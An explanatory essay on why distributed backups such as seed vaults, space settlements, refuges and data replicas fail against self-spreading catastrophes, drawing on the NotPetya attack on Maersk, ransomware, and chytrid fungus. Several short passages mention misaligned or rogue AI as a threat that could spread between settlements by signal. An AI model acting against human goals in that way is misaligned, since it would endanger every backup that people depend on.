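# Self-propagating catastrophes and the failure of distributed backups

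## What is a distributed backup, and when does it work?

A distributed backup is a set of copies kept at separate sites, so that people can restore any lost copy from the others. A site can be a server, a seed vault, an island or, in proposals for settling space, a whole planet. Distributed backups work well against one-off disasters, such as fires and asteroid impacts, which have a fixed reach and end by themselves. They can fail against a self-propagating catastrophe, which produces more of its own cause and so spreads from site to site. Such catastrophes usually involve replicators, things that make copies of themselves from materials around them. Organisms and computer worms are replicators, and a machine that built other machines like itself would be one too. When humanity itself is at stake, the subject falls under existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of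 human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, on the Norwegian Arctic island of Spitsbergen, is a working example. Norway opened it inside a mountain in 2008 to store, for free, duplicates from the world's genebanks (institutions that keep seeds of crop varieties and their wild relatives). It now holds more than 1.4 million samples from over 130 genebanks, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026). One of the first depositors was ICARDA, the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas, whose genebank was then at Tel Hadia, just outside Aleppo in Syria. War broke out in Syria in 2011, and most of the staff left in 2012. The few Syrians who stayed kept packing seeds and had sent another 14,363 accessions (catalogued samples) to Svalbard by 2014.

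The Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020) reports that 83% of the 141,052 accessions at Tel Hadia had a duplicate in the Svalbard vault, and a further 13,939 had gone to Turkey's national genebank. ICARDA lost 1,657 accessions to the war. It withdrew its seeds from Svalbard in 2015, 2017 and 2019 and grew out more than 30,000 samples a year at new stations in Lebanon and Morocco. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* records that no other genebank had needed its deposits back at the time of the last withdrawal.

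Zakaria Kehel, who runs ICARDA's genebank operations in Morocco, told Nature Middle East that safety duplication is "like an insurance policy", and that ICARDA had not begun its deposits with political instability in mind. Much of the method's appeal is that a distant duplicate protects against unforeseen causes of loss, as long as they do not reach both places. But it protects only what people have copied. Ukraine made a new deposit in October 2026, its first since the full-scale invasion of 2022, and still has only about 10% of its national collection of more than 154,300 samples in Svalbard, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*. Another 51,000 samples have moved to a backup centre in western Ukraine, which is exposed to the same war.

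### The arithmetic

Suppose there are N sites, and in each period, say a century, each of them fails with chance q, whatever happens at the others. That last condition is independent loss: the loss of one site does not change the chance of losing another. The chance that all N sites fail in the same period is then

q × q × … × q = q^N.

With q = 10%, the chance of total loss per century is 1% with two sites, 0.1% with three, and one in a million with six. If the sites are less reliable, with q = 50%, it takes twenty to reach about one in a million.

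The 10% is only for illustration and is probably far too high for natural disasters. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) cites an estimate that humanity could expect another 87,000 years if natural threats were the only ones, or a risk of a little over 0.1% per century. If two planets each faced that rate independently, the chance of losing both in the same century would be about one in 750,000, so a second site would remove most of the risk from natural disasters.

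All of this assumes that the sites fail independently. A common-cause failure is the loss of several sites to one shared cause, without any spread between them. Suppose that, in addition to the 10% risk at each of six sites, there is a 0.1% chance per century of a common-cause failure that destroys all six. The total risk is then just over 0.1%, about a thousand times the figure from q^N, and adding even dozens more sites hardly reduces it. Spread between sites also breaks independence, because each loss makes further losses more likely.

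The formula also assumes that all N sites are working at the start of every period, so the surviving sites must be able to restore the others before the next loss. Restoration can be slow. ICARDA reported that it had withdrawn 116,476 accessions from Svalbard by September 2019 and had sent 71,229 back by the middle of October. At least 45,000 of the withdrawn accessions therefore had no fresh duplicate in the vault then, and the Crop Trust expected the rebuilding to last until at least 2030. Until the duplicates are replaced, fewer than N sites hold a copy. Restoration also requires a surviving organization that can carry it out. NordGen's *The Seed Vault opened for its 70th seed deposit* explains that the vault is a "black-box" store from which only the depositor can withdraw seeds, so the plan depended on ICARDA surviving the loss of its building in Syria.

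Finally, the place where the restoration happens must be free of the disaster. Syria was still at war in 2015, so ICARDA rebuilt its seed collection in two other countries. This was possible because the fighting had not spread there.

### How many sites would survival for ever take?

Any fixed number of sites will eventually all be lost. Six sites with a one-in-a-million chance of total loss per century have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 centuries. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, has remarked that the remedy takes surprisingly little, since the number of sites need only grow logarithmically for there to be a non-zero chance of surviving indefinitely.

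To see why, write N(t) for the number of sites in period t. Survival through every period has the probability

(1 − q^N(1)) × (1 − q^N(2)) × (1 − q^N(3)) × …

If no term q^N(t) equals 1, this infinite product stays above zero exactly when the sum of all the terms is finite. The risk per period therefore has to shrink fast enough that its total over all future time is finite, and shrinking towards zero doesn't guarantee this.

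Now take q = 0.1 and let N(t) = 2 log10(t). The chance of total loss in period t becomes

q^N(t) = 10^(−2 log10 t) = 1/t^2,

and the sum of 1/t^2 over all t is finite. (The formula gives zero sites at t = 1, so the count has to begin at t = 2.) From there the product comes to exactly one half. Since nobody can build 0.6 of a site, N has to be rounded up to a whole number, which lifts the chance of surviving for ever to about 73%. The cost is four sites in the hundredth century, six in the thousandth and twelve in the millionth.

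The factor of 2 matters because with N(t) = log10(t) the terms are 1/t, their sum grows without limit, and total loss is certain to happen eventually. For q = 0.1, any factor above 1 is enough. For other values of q, the same argument holds with logarithms to the base 1/q, so N(t) must grow faster when sites are weaker.

Ord claims this only for uncorrelated risks, such as asteroid impacts. The model also leaves out any danger that the settlements create.

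### Settling space as insurance

Advocates of space settlement apply the same reasoning with planets as the sites. The Wikipedia article *Space and survival* traces the idea to Louis Halle, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980 that colonies in space would keep humanity safe if there were a global nuclear war. The science writer G. Harry Stine had already warned, in an essay published in 1979, that a species confined to one planet could die out in an astronomical or other cataclysm. The Space Review's *The civilization survival scale* quotes both Stine and Stephen Hawking, who said in 2010 that humanity "shouldn't have all its eggs in one basket, or on one planet".

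Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds rockets with the goal of reaching Mars, is now the best-known advocate of making civilisation multi-planetary so that it survives. The Space Review groups Jeff Bezos with him, but Bezos wants to move heavy industry into orbit to prevent an environmental collapse on Earth, whereas a Mars settlement would be a copy of civilisation to fall back on after one.

The essay in The Space Review then ranks civilisations by what could still destroy them: a planet-wide event for one that lives on a single planet, a system-wide event for one spread around its star, and a galaxy-wide event for one spread over several stars. This is reasonable for one-off disasters such as a supernova or an impact, which have a definite reach. But the planet-wide list also includes pandemics, and ranking disasters by size doesn't account for the way a pandemic's reach depends on who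 and what travels.

Asteroids did the most to make the argument vivid. In *An Alliance to Rescue Civilization*, the journalist William Burrows (2001) told a conference of space enthusiasts that the public would keep ignoring their plans until it had a far more compelling reason than exploration. He found one in the record of impacts. A mid-air explosion over Siberia in 1908 flattened trees across an area twenty miles wide, and a body about ten kilometres wide struck what is now Yucatán at the end of the Cretaceous. Burrows's open search for a reason that would persuade the public doesn't make his case wrong, but it may help explain why advocates chose the disaster that a second planet protects against best.

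### Refuges on Earth, in orbit and on the Moon

A backup can be a refuge for people or an archive of records, seeds or other material for survivors. The alliance in Burrows's title was a proposal for an archive of human knowledge off the Earth, preferably on the Moon. The archive would be out of range of an impact or a nuclear war on Earth, but without a crew it could restore nothing until survivors on Earth had recovered enough to reach it or receive its signals. It is therefore a backup for a civilisation that has lost its libraries but still has some of its people. The writer Sylvia Engdahl supports an organisation with a more ambitious plan for a self-sufficient colony in orbit, where part of humanity could live through a natural or human-caused disaster.

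The nearest refuges would be sealed buildings on Earth. *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019), written jointly by someone who initially favoured refuges on Earth and someone who favoured space colonies, describes refuges in several countries, each with its own food, water, energy and air. Their designs would differ so that the sites share no weak point. They are meant to protect against pandemics, nuclear or volcanic winter and catastrophic climate change. A colony off the Earth would add protection against a large asteroid or a direct nuclear strike, either of which might destroy a refuge on the ground.

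A refuge on Earth would probably cost less than one on Mars. Nick D and Rob S estimated that a home for 4,000 families would cost about $1 billion, or $250,000 a family, based on the construction cost of the world's largest office building. For Mars, they started with Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a self-sustaining city of a million people and scaled it down to 16,000 residents, which gave $1.6 billion to $160 billion. Neither figure covers the full cost of a working refuge, because an office building is not airtight and grows no food, and the Mars estimate includes only transport. Earth would probably still be cheaper under better estimates, because both refuges need much of the same sealed technology, and the Mars refuge also has to be flown there.

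The advocate of space colonies eventually conceded that refuges on Earth should come first. A colony's one remaining advantage was that it is harder to abandon when no catastrophe seems near. A government could close a refuge on Earth at the next budget cut, but bringing thousands of colonists home would cost billions.

Both authors pictured refuges in which people would "wait for the catastrophe to burn itself out". This assumes, as above, that the disaster ends before restoration begins, which is reasonable for an asteroid winter. They also held that a space colony, unlike a refuge on Earth, would outlast a rogue AI or "grey goo" (runaway self-copying machines). That also requires the threat to stay on Earth.

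A simpler objection to counting other worlds as backups today is that no site off the Earth could yet survive without the Earth, let alone restore it. The closest thing to a trial was Biosphere 2, a sealed set of miniature ecosystems on about three acres in Arizona, where eight people lived from September 1991 to September 1993. Over 16 months the oxygen in the air fell from 20.9% to 14.5%, because bacteria feeding on the rich soil consumed it. Crew members had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple sums until staff outside pumped in more oxygen. William Dempster, the project's chief engineer, told Nick D and Rob S that a structure that also had to supply its own energy and all its external conditions would be "orders of magnitude more challenging".

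A colony that depends on shipments from Earth fails whenever Earth fails. The chance of losing both is therefore at least q, rather than the q^2 of two independent sites, and the colony adds nothing to N until it can survive without those shipments. Gottlieb, drawing on Cannon and Britt's work on food production, estimates that building a Martian colony able to feed a million settlers would take at least a hundred years. To restore Earth as well, the settlers would need their own ships to return.

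## Why does a disaster that copies itself defeat backups?

Even a Martian colony that could feed itself and send ships back to Earth could restore the Earth only if the disaster had stayed there. Whether it does depends on how the losses are connected. Independent losses and common-cause failures do not spread from one site to another, but in a self-propagating catastrophe one loss causes others.

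Common-cause failure and spread can look alike afterwards, because both destroy many sites at about the same time. They differ in whether saving the first site would have protected the others. If six pumps have the same faulty seal, the other five will leak even if someone repairs the first, whereas putting out a fire in the first house keeps it from spreading to the rest of the street. A badly run site is therefore mostly a danger to itself unless the disaster can spread, in which case it endangers every other site.

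Nuclear engineers have studied common-cause failure closely because reactors rely on duplicate safety equipment. In guidance published in 2018, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concluded from operating experience that such failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable. Even so, a common cause can destroy only the sites exposed to it. A seventh pump with a different seal would keep working, and the six failed pumps would not damage it.

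### How spread differs from a single blow

An asteroid carries all the energy of its impact with it, so one with half the mass at the same speed delivers half the energy. Replicators take energy and material from the places they reach, so the size of the first release matters much less. Starting with half as many replicators delays the outbreak by one doubling time, which is how long their population takes to double while material and energy last.

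A disaster can spread worldwide without copying itself. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three ways for a failure to spread around the world: natural processes that act on a global scale, human networks, and replicators. Wind can carry dust from an asteroid impact around the world, but the impact fixes the amount of dust, which eventually settles. A pathogen that passes through airports multiplies in the people it infects along the way. These mechanisms can also combine. For example, a virus that infects several species of fish would travel much faster with the help of ocean currents.

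Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, make a similar distinction based on how much damage a disaster has done when people can first respond. Some risks are already "large" at that point. Others grow afterwards, either in a few big jumps or through many moderate steps. They call the latter "cascading" and give the example of an engineered virus that grows into a pandemic. Unlike an asteroid impact, a cascading disaster may be interrupted at any of its steps, but only if people notice it early and can act faster than it spreads.

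Scattered survivors are humanity's last layer of defence in the same scheme. To cause extinction, a catastrophe must kill everyone or prevent long-term recovery. Unlike an asteroid winter, a self-propagating catastrophe with enough sites in reach has no natural end date. It continues until it runs short of sites or something removes the replicators, and any site rebuilt before then is exposed again.

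Epidemic models can describe rebuilding sites while a disaster is still spreading. In *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference*, Britton (2018) explains that an outbreak in a closed population eventually ends for lack of people to infect, but the disease can persist indefinitely if births add people without immunity. Rebuilt sites play the role of newborns. If each lost site would cause two further losses when all the others were intact, then only half the sites are intact in the long run. Rebuilding faster does not raise that share unless it also removes sources of further spread.

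A disaster that copies itself is a serious problem for any plan that relies on resettlement. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* describes how a population divided into separate groups can survive even though every group eventually dies out, provided that their risks are sufficiently uncorrelated and resettlement outpaces collapse. If the disaster spreads between groups, settlers may have nowhere safe to land, and their ships may also carry it.

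### Three routes into a backup

A replicator can reach a backup through the link that keeps the copies current, exploit a weakness that all the copies share, or use the backup itself as raw material.

Most backups need a link to the original because a copy is only as recent as its last update. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes a data store in early space settlements that could also hold information about the events leading up to a disaster. Such a record would help survivors, but the link would have to stay open while the disaster was developing.

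Suppose an infection in the original goes unnoticed for ten days, and any update during that time copies it into the backup. A backup updated every 30 days then has a one-in-three chance of being infected. One updated daily is certain to be infected, and its owner can recover only from an older version stored separately. But with monthly updates, an ordinary fire could destroy up to a month of work.

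A disaster could spread between space settlements by radio signal. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that even settlements safe from physical attack could receive harmful information at the speed of light. Its examples are pernicious ideologies and misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want).

The second route exists because copying a backup also copies its faults. Duplicate seeds of a wheat variety grow into plants susceptible to the same diseases, and people on Mars would have much the same immune systems as people on Earth. The NRC groups components in its reactor models if they have a similar manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because such components have a high potential to fail together. When sites share a weakness, whatever worked for a replicator at the first site will probably work at the next. The varied refuge designs that Nick D and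 Rob S proposed would reduce this danger for buildings and equipment, but would do little for the occupants, who must be human for the refuge to preserve humanity.

Cutting the links between sites and building each one differently would help defend against these two routes, but not against a machine that could copy itself from common raw materials. Such a machine could use a vault for its metal, rock and water, regardless of what the vault stored or what software it ran. It would need a way to reach the vault, but no open link or shared flaw. No such machine exists, and a real one might need an element that a particular site lacked. But if it could use almost any solid material, it could use almost any backup as raw material.

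### The reproduction number

Whether an outbreak can grow depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of further sites that each lost site causes to be lost. In its simplest form,

R = contacts per lost site × chance of transmission per contact.

Britton breaks the number of contacts down into the rate of contact and how long an infected person stays infectious. The chance of transmission and the infectious period depend on the disease, while the rate of contact depends on the community. R therefore depends on both the replicator and where it spreads, so the same computer worm can have a high R on an open network and an R near zero among machines that rarely connect.

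Suppose each lost site has contact with five others, and the chance of transmission is 10% each time. Then R = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The first loss causes half a further loss on average, that half causes a quarter, and so on, for an expected total of

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 sites.

This calculation treats the outbreak as a branching process, in which each loss causes a random number of further losses. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community (2018)* uses the same method for outbreaks that stay small, and also counts the first case in the total. Outbreak sizes vary widely around the average of two. In 59% of outbreaks (0.9^5), all five contacts fail to transmit, so only the first site is lost.

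Now raise the chance of transmission to 40%, so that R = 2. Losses at first double with each round of transmission. Growth slows when more and more contacts fall on sites that are already lost. To find where it stops, let z be the share of sites eventually lost. If there are N sites, the zN lost ones produce 2zN transmissions, which land at random, so each site receives an average of 2z. The chance that a given site receives none is exp(−2z). This must equal the surviving share, 1 − z, so

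z = 1 − exp(−2z),

which has the solution z ≈ 0.80. A large outbreak therefore takes about 80% of the sites. At R = 3 it would take 94%, and at R = 5 more than 99%.

Below R = 1 the only solution is z = 0, so an outbreak that starts at one site in a large population can't spread to an appreciable share of it. *Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009) gives an example in which 1% of a population is infected at the start. At R = 0.5 the disease infects another 0.9%, whereas at R = 1.5 the eventual total is 58.3%.

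Even above the threshold, an outbreak can die out by chance. Let f be the probability that an outbreak from one site dies out early. For this to happen, each of the site's five contacts must either fail to transmit (60%) or start a chain that itself dies out (40% × f). So f = (0.6 + 0.4f)^5, which gives f ≈ 0.11. When R is 2, about one outbreak in nine dies out early and the rest grow large.

The chance of a large outbreak, 89%, is thus higher than the share of sites lost in one, 80%. *Network-based analysis of stochastic SIR epidemic models with random and proportionate mixing* explains why the two figures can differ. The chance of a large outbreak depends on the contacts going out from each site, while the final share lost depends on the contacts coming in. In this example, every lost site has five outgoing contacts, but the number of incoming contacts varies, and some sites receive none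 and survive.

These formulas are for large numbers of sites, but for small numbers one can add up the possible chains directly. With six sites again, and one contact between each lost site and each of the other five, a 10% chance of transmission per contact means that the loss of one site leads to the loss of all six about 0.6% of the time. At 40%, it does so about 60% of the time. If the other five sites instead failed independently, each with a 10% chance, all five would fail one time in 100,000.

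### Mixing and distance

The 80% figure assumes random mixing, meaning that all the sites are alike and a contact is equally likely to fall on any of them. Real sites differ in how well connected they are, so a simple average of their contacts can be misleading. Imagine 100 busy sites with an R of 2 among themselves and 900 sites with no contacts at all. The average over all 1,000 sites is only 0.2, yet an outbreak that begins at a busy site can still reach about 80 of the 100. For a mixed population, Britton replaces the single average with a table of how many cases of each type one case of each type causes. R is then the table's largest eigenvalue, 2 in this example, which is the factor by which the outbreak grows per round once its mix of types has settled. The 900 isolated sites are safe, but their lack of contact also leaves their copies out of date.

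Isolation can work well against a pathogen. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) report in *No Place to Hide?* that islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally had poorer health security. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere. This suggests that being surrounded by water helped mainly by making borders easier to close, although a comparison between countries can't rule out other causes. The review also found no place on Earth that is resilient against every kind of global catastrophe.

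Distance adds a second protection, because the infection has to outlast the journey. If a disease has an average infectious period of ten days and a constant chance of recovery each day, the chance that a lone infected traveller is still infectious after a 180-day voyage is e^(−18), or about one in 66 million. A full ship is riskier, since the passengers can infect one another on the way, but a long enough voyage or quarantine can still bring R between planets below 1.

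Distance does little to stop a machine that can lie dormant. If such machines last a thousand years on average, with the same constant chance of failure, about 90% of them still work after a voyage of a hundred years. The voyage then lowers R by only about a tenth and mainly delays the next loss by a century. After arriving, a machine could also wait for material, energy or a visiting ship, which amounts to a very long infectious period. The delay helps if people use it to prepare, but it doesn't make the sites independent.

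Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*) that disease and war on one planet make trouble on the others somewhat more likely, whereas unaligned AI and vacuum collapse would probably affect them all. *Security Among The Stars* therefore holds that settling space gives its full protection only if people can keep local catastrophes from spreading to other settlements.

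How a self-copying disaster might defeat backups depends on what it consumes and how it travels. Worms and pathogens are familiar, while the other entries in the table are hypothetical. Strange matter would be a more stable form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Vacuum decay would be a change in the state of empty space that expands at about the speed of light. R does not apply to vacuum decay because it would advance as one continuous front, with no separate contacts to count.

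| Disaster | What it consumes | How it travels | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worm | Computing power and storage on machines with a suitable flaw | Networks, updates, portable drives | Disconnection, repair of the flaw, different software, clean reinstallation |
| Pathogen | The cells of living hosts | Hosts, air, water, food, carrier animals | Immunity, quarantine, too few hosts, journeys that outlast the infection |
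| Matter-converting machines | Raw materials and energy, possibly including the backup itself | Wind, water, vehicles or their own propulsion | Lack of an essential element or of energy, breakdown, active removal; distance mainly delays them |
| Strange matter | Ordinary matter that it touches | Direct contact and flying fragments | Empty gaps that no fragment crosses |
| Vacuum decay | The existing state of empty space | An expanding front at about the speed of light | No known defence |

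## What have real outbreaks done to backup copies?

The best-documented loss of a distributed backup to a computer worm came in June 2017, when NotPetya destroyed most of the network of Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. US intelligence reports blamed Russia, which was targeting businesses in Ukraine. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment for the key, but its makers designed it to destroy data, and victims could not recover their files by paying.

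### NotPetya at Maersk

The NotPetya worm reached Maersk through a software update. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how the attackers broke into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used to pay their taxes, and hid back doors in the program's updates. Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa, and from there the worm could spread with two tools. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows. Mimikatz read passwords from a computer's memory, and the worm used them to log in to other machines on the network.

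Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, told a conference that the company had patched the Windows flaw but that NotPetya spread through stolen passwords. An administrator with rights over the whole network had logged in to the M.E.Doc server the day before, so the first password the worm stole gave it access to almost everything else. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019), Banks says the worm hit 55,000 user machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, when it "basically ran out of things to infect". He guessed that it would have reached only 400 to 500 machines if nobody had held permanent administrator rights.

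Maersk's staff found backups for most of the individual servers but could not easily use them, because the worm had also destroyed the domain controllers, the servers that map the network and control who may use what. According to Steinberg and colleagues, Maersk had about 150 of these and had set them up to restore one another. If they had failed independently, even a 50% chance of failure for each would have made the chance of losing all 150 less than one in 10^45. But the controllers ran the same software, accepted the same passwords and were constantly connected to keep their copies matched, so the worm destroyed every one it could reach.

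One copy survived because an unplanned power cut had taken it off the network. Three accounts agree on the power cut but differ on where the copy was. Steinberg and colleagues place it in Ghana and say an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who took it to Britain. Banks places it in Lagos, Nigeria, as does Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018, in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019). Banks was in charge during the recovery, which favours Lagos, and the handover in Nigeria might explain the confusion.

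Disconnecting the network by hand was far too slow, taking many times longer than seven minutes. Steinberg and colleagues say it took about two hours, while Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) reports Banks's figure of six to eight hours. When a support team checked the Copenhagen office, eight of its 3,492 computers were working.

Differences between systems saved much of the data. The worm did not infect Maersk's mainframes, its Linux machines or the network that held its stored data, so the company could recover from backups there, but the index to the backups was on an infected server. Microsoft broke the worm's encryption, but staff would have had to decrypt each device separately, and Banks chose to rebuild the Windows machines from scratch.

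Maersk took ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Powell says that recovering the directory of users and machines alone took nine days, and Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* quotes him as saying that at one point in those nine days it was "an extinction-level event". Full recovery took nearly two months according to Steinberg and colleagues, and three according to Banks, who estimated that the surviving copy had saved up to four weeks.

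The cost estimates also vary, partly because they measure different things. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) reported the company's first estimate of $200 million to $300 million. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* put the effect on profitability at $250 million to $300 million, which is the best figure for the effect on that year's accounts. Banks later gave figures of $350 million in lost revenue and, in 2025, $700 million for the attack and recovery, excluding lost revenue. He didn't explain how the last figure fits with the annual report.

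Maersk could recover because NotPetya destroyed data but left the hardware intact. Staff reinstalled software on machines still on their desks, using electricity and buildings that the worm had not damaged. A machine that consumed computers for their metal would have left nothing to reinstall software on, and the power cut would not have protected the Lagos drive.

### Ransomware that looks for backups

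NotPetya destroyed backups as it spread. Ransomware criminals often look for backups, because a victim who can restore the files has less reason to pay. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warns that many kinds of ransomware try to find any backups within reach and delete or encrypt them.

The available percentages come from companies that sell protection, which benefit when the danger looks large. Veeam, which sells backup software, reported in 2025 that attackers had targeted the backups of 89% of the ransomware victims in its survey. Sophos, a security company, reported in 2024 that attackers had tried to compromise backups in 94% of cases and that 57% of the attempts had succeeded. These surveys probably establish that attacks on backups are common, but their samples are too uncertain to show whether the attacks became more or less common between the two years. *Tracking Ransomware* (2026),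 from the security vendor CYFIRMA, describes backup systems as a primary target and says attackers disable, corrupt and delete them, but it doesn't give a rate.

Stolen accounts seem to matter as much here as they did at Maersk. In the survey by Sophos (2026), 67% of ransomware victims said the incident was also their most significant identity attack, meaning one that abuses user accounts or passwords. If the same administrator's password can erase two data centres, they are not independent, even if they are in different countries.

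People usually direct these attacks, whereas a worm spreads on its own. An attacker inside the network can learn where the copies are and wait for the right moment, while NotPetya tried every machine it could reach. Ransomware figures are therefore evidence about how backups fare against an intelligent opponent, and can't be used to estimate how far an unguided replicator would spread.

### Why extra copies add so little

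Librarians and computer scientists had warned about this weakness more than a decade before NotPetya. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, criticised designers for assuming that replicas fail independently. They listed a "flash worm", which infects its targets very quickly, among the threats that could damage many replicas at once.

Most of their evidence came from more ordinary causes. A six-month study of 368 disks at Berkeley found many linked faults, and a single power outage accounted for 22% of all machine restarts. When a data centre in New York was destroyed on 11 September 2001, its work moved to a duplicate across the river, as planned. Chaos in the streets then kept staff from reaching the duplicate, which eventually could not keep running unattended.

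Baker and colleagues modelled two copies of the same data. The data is lost if the second copy fails before someone has repaired the first. Some faults are hidden, such as a stretch of disk that has silently become unreadable, so the dangerous period includes the time it takes to notice them. When hidden faults dominate, the average time until the data is lost is roughly

T = α × L^2 / (D + F),

where L is the average time between hidden faults on one copy, D the time to detect a fault and F the time to fix it. The factor α is 1 if the copies fail independently. A lower value means that the second fault tends to follow sooner after the first.

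For a commercial disk, L is 280,000 hours and F is 20 minutes. If someone checks the copies three times a year, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of 1,460 hours. The formula then gives an average of about 6,100 years before data is lost if the copies are independent, or a 0.8% chance of loss in 50 years. Setting α to 0.1 cuts the average to 613 years and raises the chance of loss to 7.8%. If nobody checks the copies, the chance is 79% even without added correlation.

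The effect grows with the number of copies. For r copies whose faults come to light immediately, Baker and colleagues obtain

T = M × (α × M / F)^(r − 1),

where M is the average time between faults on one copy. Each extra copy multiplies the lifetime of the data by α × M / F. With M at 1.4 million hours and F at 20 minutes, that is about 4.2 million for independent copies. In the worst case that they consider, further faults follow after an average of only ten repair times, and an extra copy multiplies the lifetime by just ten.

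At Maersk, the second loss came long before anyone could repair the first. The malware spread in seven minutes, and repairs took nine days, about 1,850 times as long. The formula assumes that repairs are much faster than losses, so it does not apply here. Another domain controller on the same network would have been lost too.

Baker and colleagues call their single correlation factor, α, "a vast simplification". They took the value of 0.1 from earlier work on disk arrays and thought the true value could vary by several orders of magnitude, so the percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. A firmer result, which doesn't depend on the exact value of α, is that adding copies without making them more independent improves safety much less than it seems to.

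#### Diversity, offline copies and LOCKSS

Independence between copies can come from different hardware, software, places, owners and administrators. The British Library planned its digital archive so that its equipment and software would become more varied over time and no single administrator could affect more than one copy. Baker and colleagues thought that separating administrators probably works better than requiring two people to approve each dangerous action, because in a crisis both people may share the same mistaken assumption. Variety costs money because organisations lose bulk discounts and have to train staff on several systems.

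A worm cannot reach an offline drive, but someone has to fetch, mount and read the drive to find out whether it still works. Handling and reading can damage it. An insider can also attack it, and the damage may go unnoticed for longer because people check offline copies less often. Powell concluded from NotPetya that a company needs offline backups and a routine for ensuring that they work.

LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a Stanford University system, tries to get the benefits of connected copies without letting one copy overwrite the rest. Each participating library keeps its own copy of a journal on cheap hardware. From time to time, its computer polls a sample of other libraries, which each calculate a digital fingerprint of the same material. If nearly all the fingerprints match its own, it does nothing. If nearly all disagree, it fetches a repair, and if the result is mixed,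 it raises an alarm for a human to check. The system limits the rate of these polls so that an attacker who wants to corrupt most of the copies must work slowly and risks setting off alarms.

This slowness protects against gradual corruption of the stored text. It protects much less against a worm that takes over the computers through a flaw in their common software, since the worm does not have to win any polls. Baker and colleagues noted a similar danger in automatic repair. Repair shortens the time in which a second fault can cause a loss, but an attacker who controls it can use it to spread damage.

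### Amphibians and the chytrid fungus

Chytrid, a fungus that infects amphibians' skin, has caused the largest recorded loss of wild animal species to a disease. It disrupts the movement of salts and water through the skin and can stop the heart. Scheele et al. (2019) linked it to declines in at least 501 amphibian species over half a century, including 90 presumed extinctions. Of the species that declined, 12% showed signs of recovery and 39% were still declining.

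The count of 501 is disputed. In a 2020 comment in *Science*, Max Lambert and colleagues argued that the data and methods behind it were deficient, and that it remained an open question which species the fungus had affected and how many. Scheele's team replied that the critics had looked at too narrow a range of evidence, and stood by the number. The count is hard to settle largely because declines peaked in the 1980s and scientists did not describe the fungus until the late 1990s, so for many species nobody had tested the animals while they were dying. Still, researchers in the field have watched the fungus arrive and frogs die, which makes it hard to doubt that the fungus can destroy many populations of many species.

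A pathogen that infects only one species tends to run out of hosts as that species becomes rare. But the chytrid fungus can also live on tolerant species in the same streams and ponds, so it can keep infecting a vulnerable frog species until the last frog dies. A species with populations in many valleys is therefore less safe than you would expect from their number. Chytrid did the most harm to species with small ranges, in wet climates and at high elevations in Australia and the Americas.

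Some species survive mainly in captivity. Panamanian golden frogs, for example, live in zoos and breeding centres, and nobody has reliably seen one in the wild since about 2009. Quarantine and antifungal drugs keep the fungus out of such colonies, but the colonies cannot restock the streams while the fungus remains there.

Conservationists bred the Mallorcan midwife toad in captivity as a backup for the wild population and released the offspring on Mallorca. Susan Walker and colleagues reported in 2008 that the programme had probably brought chytrid fungus to the island, after the toads caught it from a South African frog species kept at the same breeding facility. Another team later cleared the fungus from ponds by treating tadpoles and disinfecting the drained sites. This was possible because the ponds were few and small and remained usable despite the fungus.

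Resistance, isolation and treatment have all kept amphibians alive, and each works because chytrid needs the living skin of a susceptible animal. A machine that could build itself from rock and water would not have this limit. Chytrid's survival on tolerant frogs also suggests that a replicator with several sources of material may persist after exhausting the one that people care about.

### Tasmanian devils

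People set up an insurance population of Tasmanian devils, which are meat-eating marsupials, while devil facial tumour disease was still spreading. The disease is a cancer whose cells pass from one devil to another, usually through bites. Observers first saw it in north-eastern Tasmania in 1996. The wild population fell from about 53,000 that year to about 17,000 in 2020, according to one widely used estimate.

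The disease took years to cross Tasmania, so conservationists had time to collect healthy devils from the west, which it had not yet reached. They began in 2005 and quarantined these founders because an infected animal can look healthy for months. They then spread the founders' descendants among zoos and wildlife parks, many on the Australian mainland. In 2012 and 2013 they also released 28 devils on Maria Island, off Tasmania's east coast, and that group grew to around a hundred. Water and controlled transfers have kept the tumours out.

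Moving a backup population to a safe site can harm the wildlife already there. BirdLife Tasmania reported in 2021 that a colony of about 3,000 breeding pairs of little penguins had disappeared from Maria Island after the devils arrived.

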